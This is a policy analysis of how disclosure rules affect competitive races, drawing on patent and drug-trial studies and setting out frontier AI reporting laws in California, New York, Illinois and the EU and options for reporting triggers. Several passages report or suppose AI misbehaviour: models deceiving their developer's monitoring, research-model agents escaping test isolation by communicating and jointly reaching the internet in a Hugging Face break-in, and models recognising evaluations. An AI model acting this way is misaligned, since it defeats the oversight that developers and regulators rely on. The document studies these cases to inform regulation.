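Overlap between patents is more informative than citations, which show that someone knew of an earlier patent but not whether anyone copied it or hurried. After the law, overlap fell between nearly identical patents and rose between distant but related ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Inventors seem to have avoided work others had already done and borrowed more from neighbouring areas.

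Companies also spent more on research when inventions in their field became public earlier. Each 16 months of earlier publication was associated with a 4% rise in research spending. The change in timing was largest for companies that had patented in the slowest-moving parts of the patent office. This estimate is less secure than the one for citations because a whole company has no European twin unaffected by the law, so anything else that happened around 2000 in fields where the patent office was slow could have contributed. The estimate is also a net effect, since a company loses lead time when its own patents become public and gains knowledge from everyone else's (Valentine, 2019, *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*). Whether the extra money went on chasing rivals or on opportunities revealed by rivals' patents cannot be determined from spending data.

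The law let applicants opt out of publication if they sought no patent abroad. Publication increased citations most in fields where many applicants opted out, presumably because they valued secrecy more. Disclosure may therefore matter more in an industry as secretive as frontier AI.

### Rivals' failures in drug development

A patent application describes something its inventor thinks will work, but drug companies also have to interpret each other's failures. When one company's drug fails, the others have a reason to continue because they face one fewer competitor, but the failure may also mean that their own drugs will fail, which is a reason to stop.

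Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated these two effects using 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease, and phase II is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works in patients. Krieger sorted rivals' failures by whether the failed drug targeted the same disease as the project and whether it used the same biological mechanism.

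When a drug failed, companies with projects using the same mechanism for the same disease dropped them at more than double the usual rate over the next two quarters. Companies normally drop about 1.2% of projects each quarter, so the rate would rise to roughly 2.5%. A failure with the same mechanism in a different disease raised the rate by 18%. A failure in the same disease with a different mechanism had no clear effect on average.

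Krieger compared each project with others of the same age in the same disease area that had not just received news of a competitor's failure. The estimate is causal if the timing of the news is close to random. The main threat to this interpretation is that two similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger found no unusual rise in exits during the three quarters before the news, and the results were similar among projects less likely to have been failing anyway. Some companies also said they were responding to a competitor's failure. After Incyte announced in 2018 that a cancer drug had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug and cited Incyte's result, and Bristol-Myers dropped three trials.

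In *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) likewise found that companies abandon more trials when more of their peers disclose closely related results. This field evidence fits the laboratory contests described earlier, in which publishing failures reduced innovation.

Publishing failed AI research would not necessarily slow the race. Krieger calculates that learning from rivals' failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending. A drug company can move such money to another disease, where it may have different competitors. But AI developers are mostly pursuing the same prize, so a developer that learned of a rival's failed approach could move its computing power to a more promising one.

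### Compulsory trial results

Krieger studied how companies react to news, but much of that news came from announcements in which companies chose what details to disclose. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required companies to publish detailed trial results. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied the law's effect in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, using 24,608 yearly observations of company-sponsored projects from 2002 to 2012.

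Their comparison relies on a 2004 announcement by leading medical journals that they would publish only trials registered in a public database. Academics need to publish, so companies working on diseases with many academic trials already had plenty of information by 2007. They learned less from the new law than companies working on diseases where industry ran most of the trials. After 2007, suspensions rose more and new projects fell more in the industry-dominated diseases. Across all projects, the likelihood of suspension rose by about 5%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to learning from failure, since the great majority of drug projects fail and most of the newly public results would therefore have been discouraging.

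Hsu and colleagues' explanation probably overstates how much the 2007 law increased the reporting of failed trials. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues note that the law did not require companies to report results from trials of drugs that regulators never approved. Rivals had the most to learn from those failures. Companies may still have reported more than they had to, and rivals may have learned from the failed trials of approved drugs.

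A 2017 regulation, known as the Final Rule, closed this gap. Cunningham and colleagues find that the share of company-run phase II trials with public results within two years of finishing rose from 68% to 78%. Most of the increase came from unsuccessful trials. But research also slowed. The median length of a phase II trial rose from about 700 days to about 900. Before the rule, nearly 70% of phase I trials led to another trial of the same drug within a year, and afterwards fewer than half did. Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to see their rivals' results before spending more themselves.

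These are before-and-after comparisons, so rising costs or a change in trial methods could also explain the changes. Among trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors, the two-year reporting rate rose even more, from around 20% to around 60%, yet these trials slowed down little if at all. The work of reporting is therefore unlikely to explain the companies' delays, although non-commercial trials may differ from company trials in other ways.

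The best evidence of waiting comes from cancer trials. If companies were waiting for each other's results, they should have slowed most when many similar trials had finished but not yet reported. Cunningham and colleagues find this pattern only after the rule took effect. Each doubling of the number of unreported trials of related drugs then lowered a trial's monthly chance of finishing by roughly an extra 0.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.8%. A general rise in costs would not easily produce this pattern. Because the pattern did not appear before the rule, Krieger's assumption that companies do not wait for each other's results was probably reasonable for the years before 2014.

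A disclosure rule can therefore change what companies do before anyone reads a report. In medicine, the resulting delay harms patients, who get useful drugs later, but delay could be beneficial in a race where speed itself is dangerous.

### News that a rival is making progress

A capability report is usually news of success, so the most relevant evidence is on how companies respond when a rival does well, and that evidence is more limited. Zhang found that drug companies invested less in a disease area after a strong rival announced it was starting an early trial there, but invested more after a weak rival did. This fits the idea that news of a lead discourages competitors only if they doubt they can catch up. It also suggests that a report from an AI developer seen as weak might lead rivals to invest more than a report from an acknowledged leader would. However, these announcements were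 voluntary, and companies that announce trials may differ from those that don't.

Cunningham and colleagues examined phase II successes whatever reporting rule applied. Other companies became more likely to start trials when more drugs with the same mechanism had succeeded. A one-standard-deviation rise in these successes was associated with an increase of 1.65 percentage points in the monthly chance of starting a phase II trial. Companies became less likely to start trials when more drugs for the same type of disease had succeeded, apparently because the market was filling up. A one-standard-deviation rise in those successes was associated with a decrease of 1.08 points. Both changes are large compared with the average chance of about 1%. The regressions adjust for the drug and the month, but a scientific advance could still prompt both the successes and the new trials, so these are not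 clean estimates of cause and effect.

An AI capability report could attract imitators and deter competitors at the same time. Ding describes a similar tension in a model by Shao and colleagues (2026), where rivals learn from a milestone that a goal is feasible and that the leader has pulled further ahead. Firms in the model disclose when the deterrent effect is stronger.

Some companies seem to publish their inventions to deter rivals. Glaeser and Landsman (2019), in *Deterrent Disclosure*, found that patent applicants in more competitive industries disclose their inventions sooner. Because competitive industries may differ from others in many ways, Glaeser and Landsman also studied changes in import tariffs, which expose an industry to more competition for reasons that probably have little to do with its inventions. This strengthens the case that competition causes earlier disclosure, but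 it does not establish that disclosure deters rivals. Hegde and colleagues found that under 1% of applicants ask the patent office to publish early, before 18 months.

Companies may also withhold information for competitive reasons. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* estimates that the approval of a competitor's drug makes a company 13% less likely to report its own trial results. If AI developers behaved similarly, they would publish fewer voluntary reports just after a rival pulled ahead.

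### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

The law protects inventors in both fields. Once the patent office grants a patent, its owner can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention after the application became public. A company with a newly approved drug typically gets at least five years of exclusive rights. Hsu and colleagues give this exclusivity as a reason companies gained little from studying each other's successes. A capability report gives an AI developer no comparable right to stop others from building the same capability, so imitation and pursuit would probably be stronger in AI.

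AI developers can also respond much faster than drug companies. A drug trial took years to run, whereas OpenAI started work on open mathematics problems within days of hearing a rumour. A rule requiring AI capabilities to be published after 18 months would mostly reveal the capabilities of models that developers had already replaced. AI developers also lose more by waiting when a few months' lead might decide the race, so they may not slow down as drug companies did.

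The effect of a rival's failure also depends on the number of competitors. In a crowded market, one failure barely changes the prize for the rest. Krieger found that when there were few competitors, a company became less likely to abandon its drug project after a rival's drug failed, if that drug targeted the same disease through a different mechanism. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so news of a setback at one could encourage the others to continue.

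Even with these differences, the data support the assumption, common to the models of public warnings, that rivals notice news about each other and change their plans. They also give some support to Gan's argument that publishing research findings can slow a race, though the drug companies seem to have slowed because they could learn for free, not because they had lost hope of getting ahead.

These studies mostly measure spending, trials and patents, so they do not test the one-shot models' warning that close rivals cut precautions. A failed drug can hurt patients and its maker, but it does not destroy other drug companies, so they lack the shared reason to hold back that makes pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Hsu and colleagues do report an encouraging decline in serious adverse events with drugs from the companies most exposed to the 2007 law. But drug companies must satisfy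 a regulator before they can sell anything, so they have much less room than frontier AI developers to trade safety for speed.

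## What frontier AI laws require developers to report

Unlike drug companies, frontier AI developers don't need a regulator's approval to sell their products in the US or the EU. Lawmakers have mostly required developers to file reports instead, some public and some only for officials. California's law and the EU's already apply. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does much of Illinois's.

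### The revoked federal rule

The first American reporting requirement was federal, and the reports were confidential. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security, their safety test results, and who held the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which are needed to run a copy). In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover work planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

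### Who has to report

The order's threshold remains in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which applies to any company that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with no products could therefore train an enormous model without counting as large. Smaller developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the act's fines apply only to large developers.

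New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. New York's governor signed an amendment finalizing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed that summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because frontier developers operate in all three states.

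The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. A developer may therefore have to report a model that is still in training, which no state law requires.

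The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice details one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

In the table, a dagger (†) marks items likely to reveal capability. The others mainly reveal safety practice.

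| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500m revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations |
| Published | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments and results at release† | Same | Same, plus a redacted yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage risk† |
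| For officials only | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally quarterly†; incident reports† | Same | Same | Full model report, including plans for the next six months†; forecasts of reaching new risk levels†; incident reports† |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
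| Permitted redactions | In published documents, for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, including in the audit report | Commercial secrets and details of safeguards in public summaries; in reports to officials, almost none |
| Secrecy | Filings exempt from public-records law | Same | Same, including auditors' papers | Confidentiality rules in the AI Act |
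| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Same as New York | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The government also set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers must send the results of this work to the science ministry but, as under the revoked American order, need not publish them.

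### What the state laws make public

The main public document under each state law is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

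The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the precautions it then takes, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

The second public document is a transparency report, due by the day the model is released. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by including all this in the document it already publishes with each model.

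Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and transparency reports in New York and California identical. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the topics, while California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The bigger difference is that New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could grow without a new statute.

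New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. A competitor can learn little about the developer's models from this list, but the list may interest a government worried about foreign investors.

Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent firm each year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

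### One model under SB 53

SB 53 requires public and confidential disclosures at different stages of a model's development and use. For example, a large developer might finish training a model in January 2027, use it internally for six months, release it in July and discover a serious incident in August.

In January, the company's framework should already be on its website. It must cover how the company decides whether to use a new model extensively internally, and how it manages the risks of doing so. But the company doesn't have to announce that the new model exists.

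By April, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. New York's office must agree to any change. The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that had made none would have nothing to summarise, but it would break the law if it had committed to one in its own framework. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summary, which is exempt from public-records requests.

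In May, the company gives an outside testing organisation access to the model. The act does not count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so the company still does not have to publish anything.

In July, the company releases the model with a transparency report. This may be the first official document in which competitors can read about the system, which the company has used for half a year. The company can redact the report, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the original for five years, but the act does not give the Office of Emergency Services a right to see it.

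If staff at a frontier developer find that a model has been deceiving the company's monitoring systems during ordinary work, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the company has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. On the office's form, the company gives the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The public may learn of the incident only from the office's next annual report, which contains anonymised totals. Because there are so few frontier developers, a competitor might still guess which company had the incident.

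Many alarming events would not clearly qualify as incidents under the act's four categories. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. A third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Only the category for deceptive models, the one in this example, covers near misses.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is a hard case for these reporting laws. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes most of the agents as instances of an unreleased research model undergoing a test of its hacking skills. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so whether SB 53 covers the event would depend on whether escaping in this way counts as using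 "deceptive techniques" against the developer, and on whether the test was designed to elicit such behaviour. New York and Illinois set shorter deadlines but have almost the same definitions, so the same question would arise under their laws.

### What the European Commission receives

A developer that follows the EU Code sends officials much more. Before it puts a model on the European market, it must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report describes the model's design, training and abilities, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. It includes all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. It also describes how the model has been used to develop other models, so it covers some internal use before release.

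The most revealing disclosures concern future models. The developer must outline the techniques it will use to improve the model over the next six months, and how the resulting models may differ in ability. It should report any new architectures or scaling laws (formulas relating a model's performance to the resources used in training) that would change the risks. Its safety framework, which it also gives the AI Office, would probably be very valuable to a competitor because it must estimate when the developer will have a model in a higher risk level than any it has yet built.

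A developer normally sends the AI Office a new report every six months on each model that is among its most capable on the market. If the office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but must provide an interim version without delay. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if no one is injured, so the Code would require them to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it covered the model involved.

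Developers have to publish less under the Code than under the state laws. They must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they need not publish any for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, request a recall in serious cases and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the 3% limit, a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far above the American maximums.

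### Which reports reveal capability

The three state laws don't require developers to publish scores on ordinary tests of ability, or to say how advanced their unreleased models are. Most of what the laws require them to publish is about procedure. For example, a framework shows that a company will take extra precautions once a model can help make a biological weapon, but not whether any of its models can.

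Of the information developers make public, the summary of risk results at release is the most likely to reveal a model's capabilities. It often adds little, because by then competitors can buy access to the model and run their own tests. But it can reveal abilities that the developer's filters block. If the developer tested the model with its filters off and reports that it was dangerously good at hacking, competitors learn something they could not easily find out by using the product.

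Developers often reveal more than the law requires. SB 53 encourages this, and much of what competitors learn from a company's release documents comes from test scores the company chose to publish.

The confidential items reveal more than the public ones because they cover unreleased models or future plans. A quarterly summary may show officials that a company has a model too dangerous to sell, and an incident report may show that a model can defeat its developer's monitoring. This arrangement resembles the compulsory confidential reporting that did best in Ding's example. Every large developer has to file summaries of its internal assessments, so only an incident filing would stand out to a rival.

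The same division does little for pacing, which depends on companies learning in time that a rival has sped up. None of these laws requires officials to warn competitors, who still have to wait for a release, a leak or a voluntary announcement.

### Trade secrets

Developers mainly object that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets. When Google agreed to sign the EU Code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would destroy the value of trade secrets.

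California's legislature made several concessions to opponents before it passed SB 53, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill. Lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. New York later reduced its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster notes.

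Supporters of disclosure can reply that the state laws require summaries, let developers remove trade secrets and keep the sensitive filings out of public records. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The American Enterprise Institute generally favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

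The reply seems strong enough for the state laws. A developer decides what counts as a trade secret, and the larger danger is that it will remove too much. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. But officials can hardly check a redaction without a right to see the removed text. Illinois's auditors partly solve this problem because they can compare the redacted version with the original.

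The objection has more force against the EU Code, since the AI Office receives the technical plans that a competitor would want. The Code relies on confidentiality to protect developers, which works only if the AI Office can keep secrets. This matters all the more because the office collects plans from all the leading companies. Developers may redact information only where national security law requires it. Since the AI Office belongs to a foreign government from the perspective of American developers, the US government could in principle use that exception to limit what they send.

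### Sharing reports among US states

A frontier model can cause harm anywhere in the country, but only three states will receive confidential reports. The wording of each state's act determines whether that state can warn other states.

California may share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government, or "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has a similar list of recipients for incident reports. Neither provision names other states' governments as recipients or covers the quarterly summaries on internal use. Officials in both states must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing anything.

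New York's law is broader and lets the state's AI office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Narayan argues that New York could therefore share reports nationwide without new legislation, through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would be convenient for New York because its AI office is part of its financial regulator.

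The plan would give emergency planners in the other 47 states some warning of dangers that companies have found in unreleased models. But reports sent to dozens of recipients would be harder to keep confidential than reports sent to three, and leaks to rivals would undo much of the benefit of confidential reporting. Under New York's act, reports that the state shares are exempt from its freedom-of-information law, but a copy in Ohio would presumably be subject to Ohio's. New York would therefore need to confirm that each recipient could keep the reports confidential.

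### Federal law and pre-emption

Federal law covers only some of the same events. Merken and Scarcella note that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety.

Congress has argued for more than a year about whether federal law should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed a narrower plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft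 also faced opposition from the right, where Representative Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July, some of the same lawmakers introduced its frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill, now the main one before Congress, resembles the state laws but differs in several ways that affect reporting.

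The bill would measure a developer's size by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer would need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, which would bring in some research-heavy companies that the states treat as small. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" ones, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill defines an incident to include any loss of control over a model and any theft of its weights, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would much more clearly qualify. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, so every state could get some of the information that New York might otherwise share.

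A federal AI bill introduced with five original cosponsors from both parties would set uniform national standards, which its sponsors want in order to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another federal bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. In September 2026 senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm.

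All three state acts let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has approved as at least equally strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would approve a federal rule only if the rule also required independent audits. Congress could pre-empt the state laws without meeting any of these conditions.

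## Triggers, detail and timing of capability reports

So far, lawmakers have mostly tied reporting to a training-compute threshold and a release date, with confidential summaries in between. A drafter could choose a different trigger, ask for more or less detail, or move the due date. Each choice changes what rivals can work out about the developer.

### Four possible triggers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and running times. But compute does not directly measure what a model can do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws assume larger training runs are the path to more capable AI, while companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.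 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that better algorithms let a smaller training run match an older, larger one, so a developer can eventually reach today's frontier without crossing today's compute threshold. Rivals learn little from news that a company has passed 10²⁶ operations, because they already know who can afford such a run.

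Dangerous-capability tests measure more directly what officials want to know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates measures what the model contributes. If test results trigger reports, a developer can avoid reporting by testing half-heartedly, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated.

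Fixed test scores also go out of date. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so honest scores cannot go much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting them. A law triggered by a score of 85% on MMLU would now cover every serious developer. While a test is still hard, however, rivals learn more from a test-score trigger than from a compute trigger, because a notice reveals that a particular ability is achievable and who has achieved it.

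An internal-deployment trigger applies when staff start using a model for real work. It catches systems that a release rule misses, which is why ARI wants federal rules to cover internal use. A developer could avoid the trigger by calling a working model a trial, or by improving an existing model in steps too small to count as a new one. Rivals would learn from a report that the developer has a better model than those it sells, and perhaps when to expect the next release. The report could also reveal what the model can do. *Internal AI Risk Reporting Standard for Frontier Developers* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking at means, motive and opportunity to assess the risk that a model misbehaves or an insider misuses it, and an account of a model's means is largely a capability report.

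The share of AI research done by AI indicates how quickly a developer might produce its next model. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed this share as a public measure of progress and gave a snapshot of its own figures. It also planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such figures. No standard defines what counts as one piece of research or what it means for AI to lead it, so a developer could change its share by dividing the work differently. It might overstate the share to impress investors or understate it to avoid a rule. This trigger is probably the most likely to make rivals try to catch up, since a reported sharp rise gives them reason to expect the gap to widen.

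### What a rival infers from a notice

Suppose a firm has a capability of 3.5 and believes its rival is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. The two are within 1 of each other if the rival is above 2.5, so the firm puts the chance of a close race at 1.5/4, or 37.5%. Now suppose a law requires a public notice when a developer passes a set level.

| Trigger | News about the rival | Where the rival could be | Chance of being within 1 |
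|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 0 to 4 | 37.5% |
| 3 | Notice | 3 to 4 | 100% |
| 3 | Silence | 0 to 3 | 16.7% |
| 1 | Notice | 1 to 4 | 50% |
| 1 | Silence | 0 to 1 | 0% |

With the trigger at 3, a notice makes the firm certain that the race is close, while silence more than halves its estimate of that probability. With the trigger at 1, a notice raises the estimate only to 50%, and silence, which occurs only a quarter of the time, rules out a close race. Silence is informative only if the firm trusts its rival to obey the law.

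The rule cannot make the race look closer on average. With the trigger at 3, a quarter of possible rivals would send a notice and three quarters would not, so the weighted average of 100% and 16.7% is again 37.5%. The drafter can only choose which situations cause alarm. A high public trigger causes alarm when the two leaders are close, which is when one-shot models predict the deepest cuts in precautions. But a high trigger also identifies the systems defenders most need to know about, which is a reason to send those notices through a confidential channel.

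The same notice might lead a weaker firm to give up or gamble. Before the notice, a firm with a capability of 1.5 would have a 50% chance of being within 1 of its rival's capability. Learning that the rival had passed 3 would reduce that chance to zero.

These figures show what a firm should infer, but not how careful it will then be or how the rival will prepare for the firm's response. A rival that knew about the trigger might hold its system at 2.9 or delay the test that would show it had reached 3. Predicting the effect on safety would require an equilibrium model in which both sides consider the trigger when choosing their precautions, and the rival also considers it when choosing how to report.

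### Scores, bands and pooled figures

An exact score gives rivals the most information. If the law required the rival in the example to publish its score of 3.4, the firm would learn that the gap was only 0.1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the size of the gap determines how far the leader cuts its precautions. If the rival reported only a band, between 2 and 4, the firm would not know the exact gap and would put the chance of a close race at 75%.

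A pass-or-fail result can reveal as much as a band, depending on where the threshold is. If the maximum score is 4, "above 3" means the same as "between 3 and 4". Pass-or-fail reporting works better for showing that a developer has stayed below an agreed limit, and cryptographic proofs might eventually let the developer prove this without showing anyone the score.

Pooled figures, which combine the results of several developers, hide little when there are few developers. With two, either can work out the other's score from the average. Suppose instead that there are three, and a firm that scores 3.5 learns that the industry average is 3. The other two scores must add up to 5.5, so at least one is 2.75 or higher. The firm is now certain that it has a close rival, whereas before seeing the average it would have put the chance at 61%.

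Another option is to publish an outside evaluator's verdict and withhold the evidence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it.

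In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that AI had roughly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks. The redactions may have kept rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but rivals still learned of the reported speedup, which was the information most likely to make them hurry.

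### The dispute over perplexity

Bands and limits are useful for comparing developers only if everyone measures the same thing. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared yardstick. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in its first stage of training (pretraining) it learns to predict the next one. Perplexity measures how badly it does on text it has not seen before. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually quote the logarithm,

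L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They also call L the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

OpenAI published values of L for its own models, measured on internal source code according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a stated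 milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, inferred from them that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly up to GPT-6.2, and that an internal model was further ahead still. Defenders learned much less, because they cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 which software to patch.

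Anthropic replied twelve days later with its own curve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, both from OpenAI, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability.

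*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, a Chinese commentary by 极客慢生活 (2026), gives more of Anthropic's figures. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than o3 (about 0.90) but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

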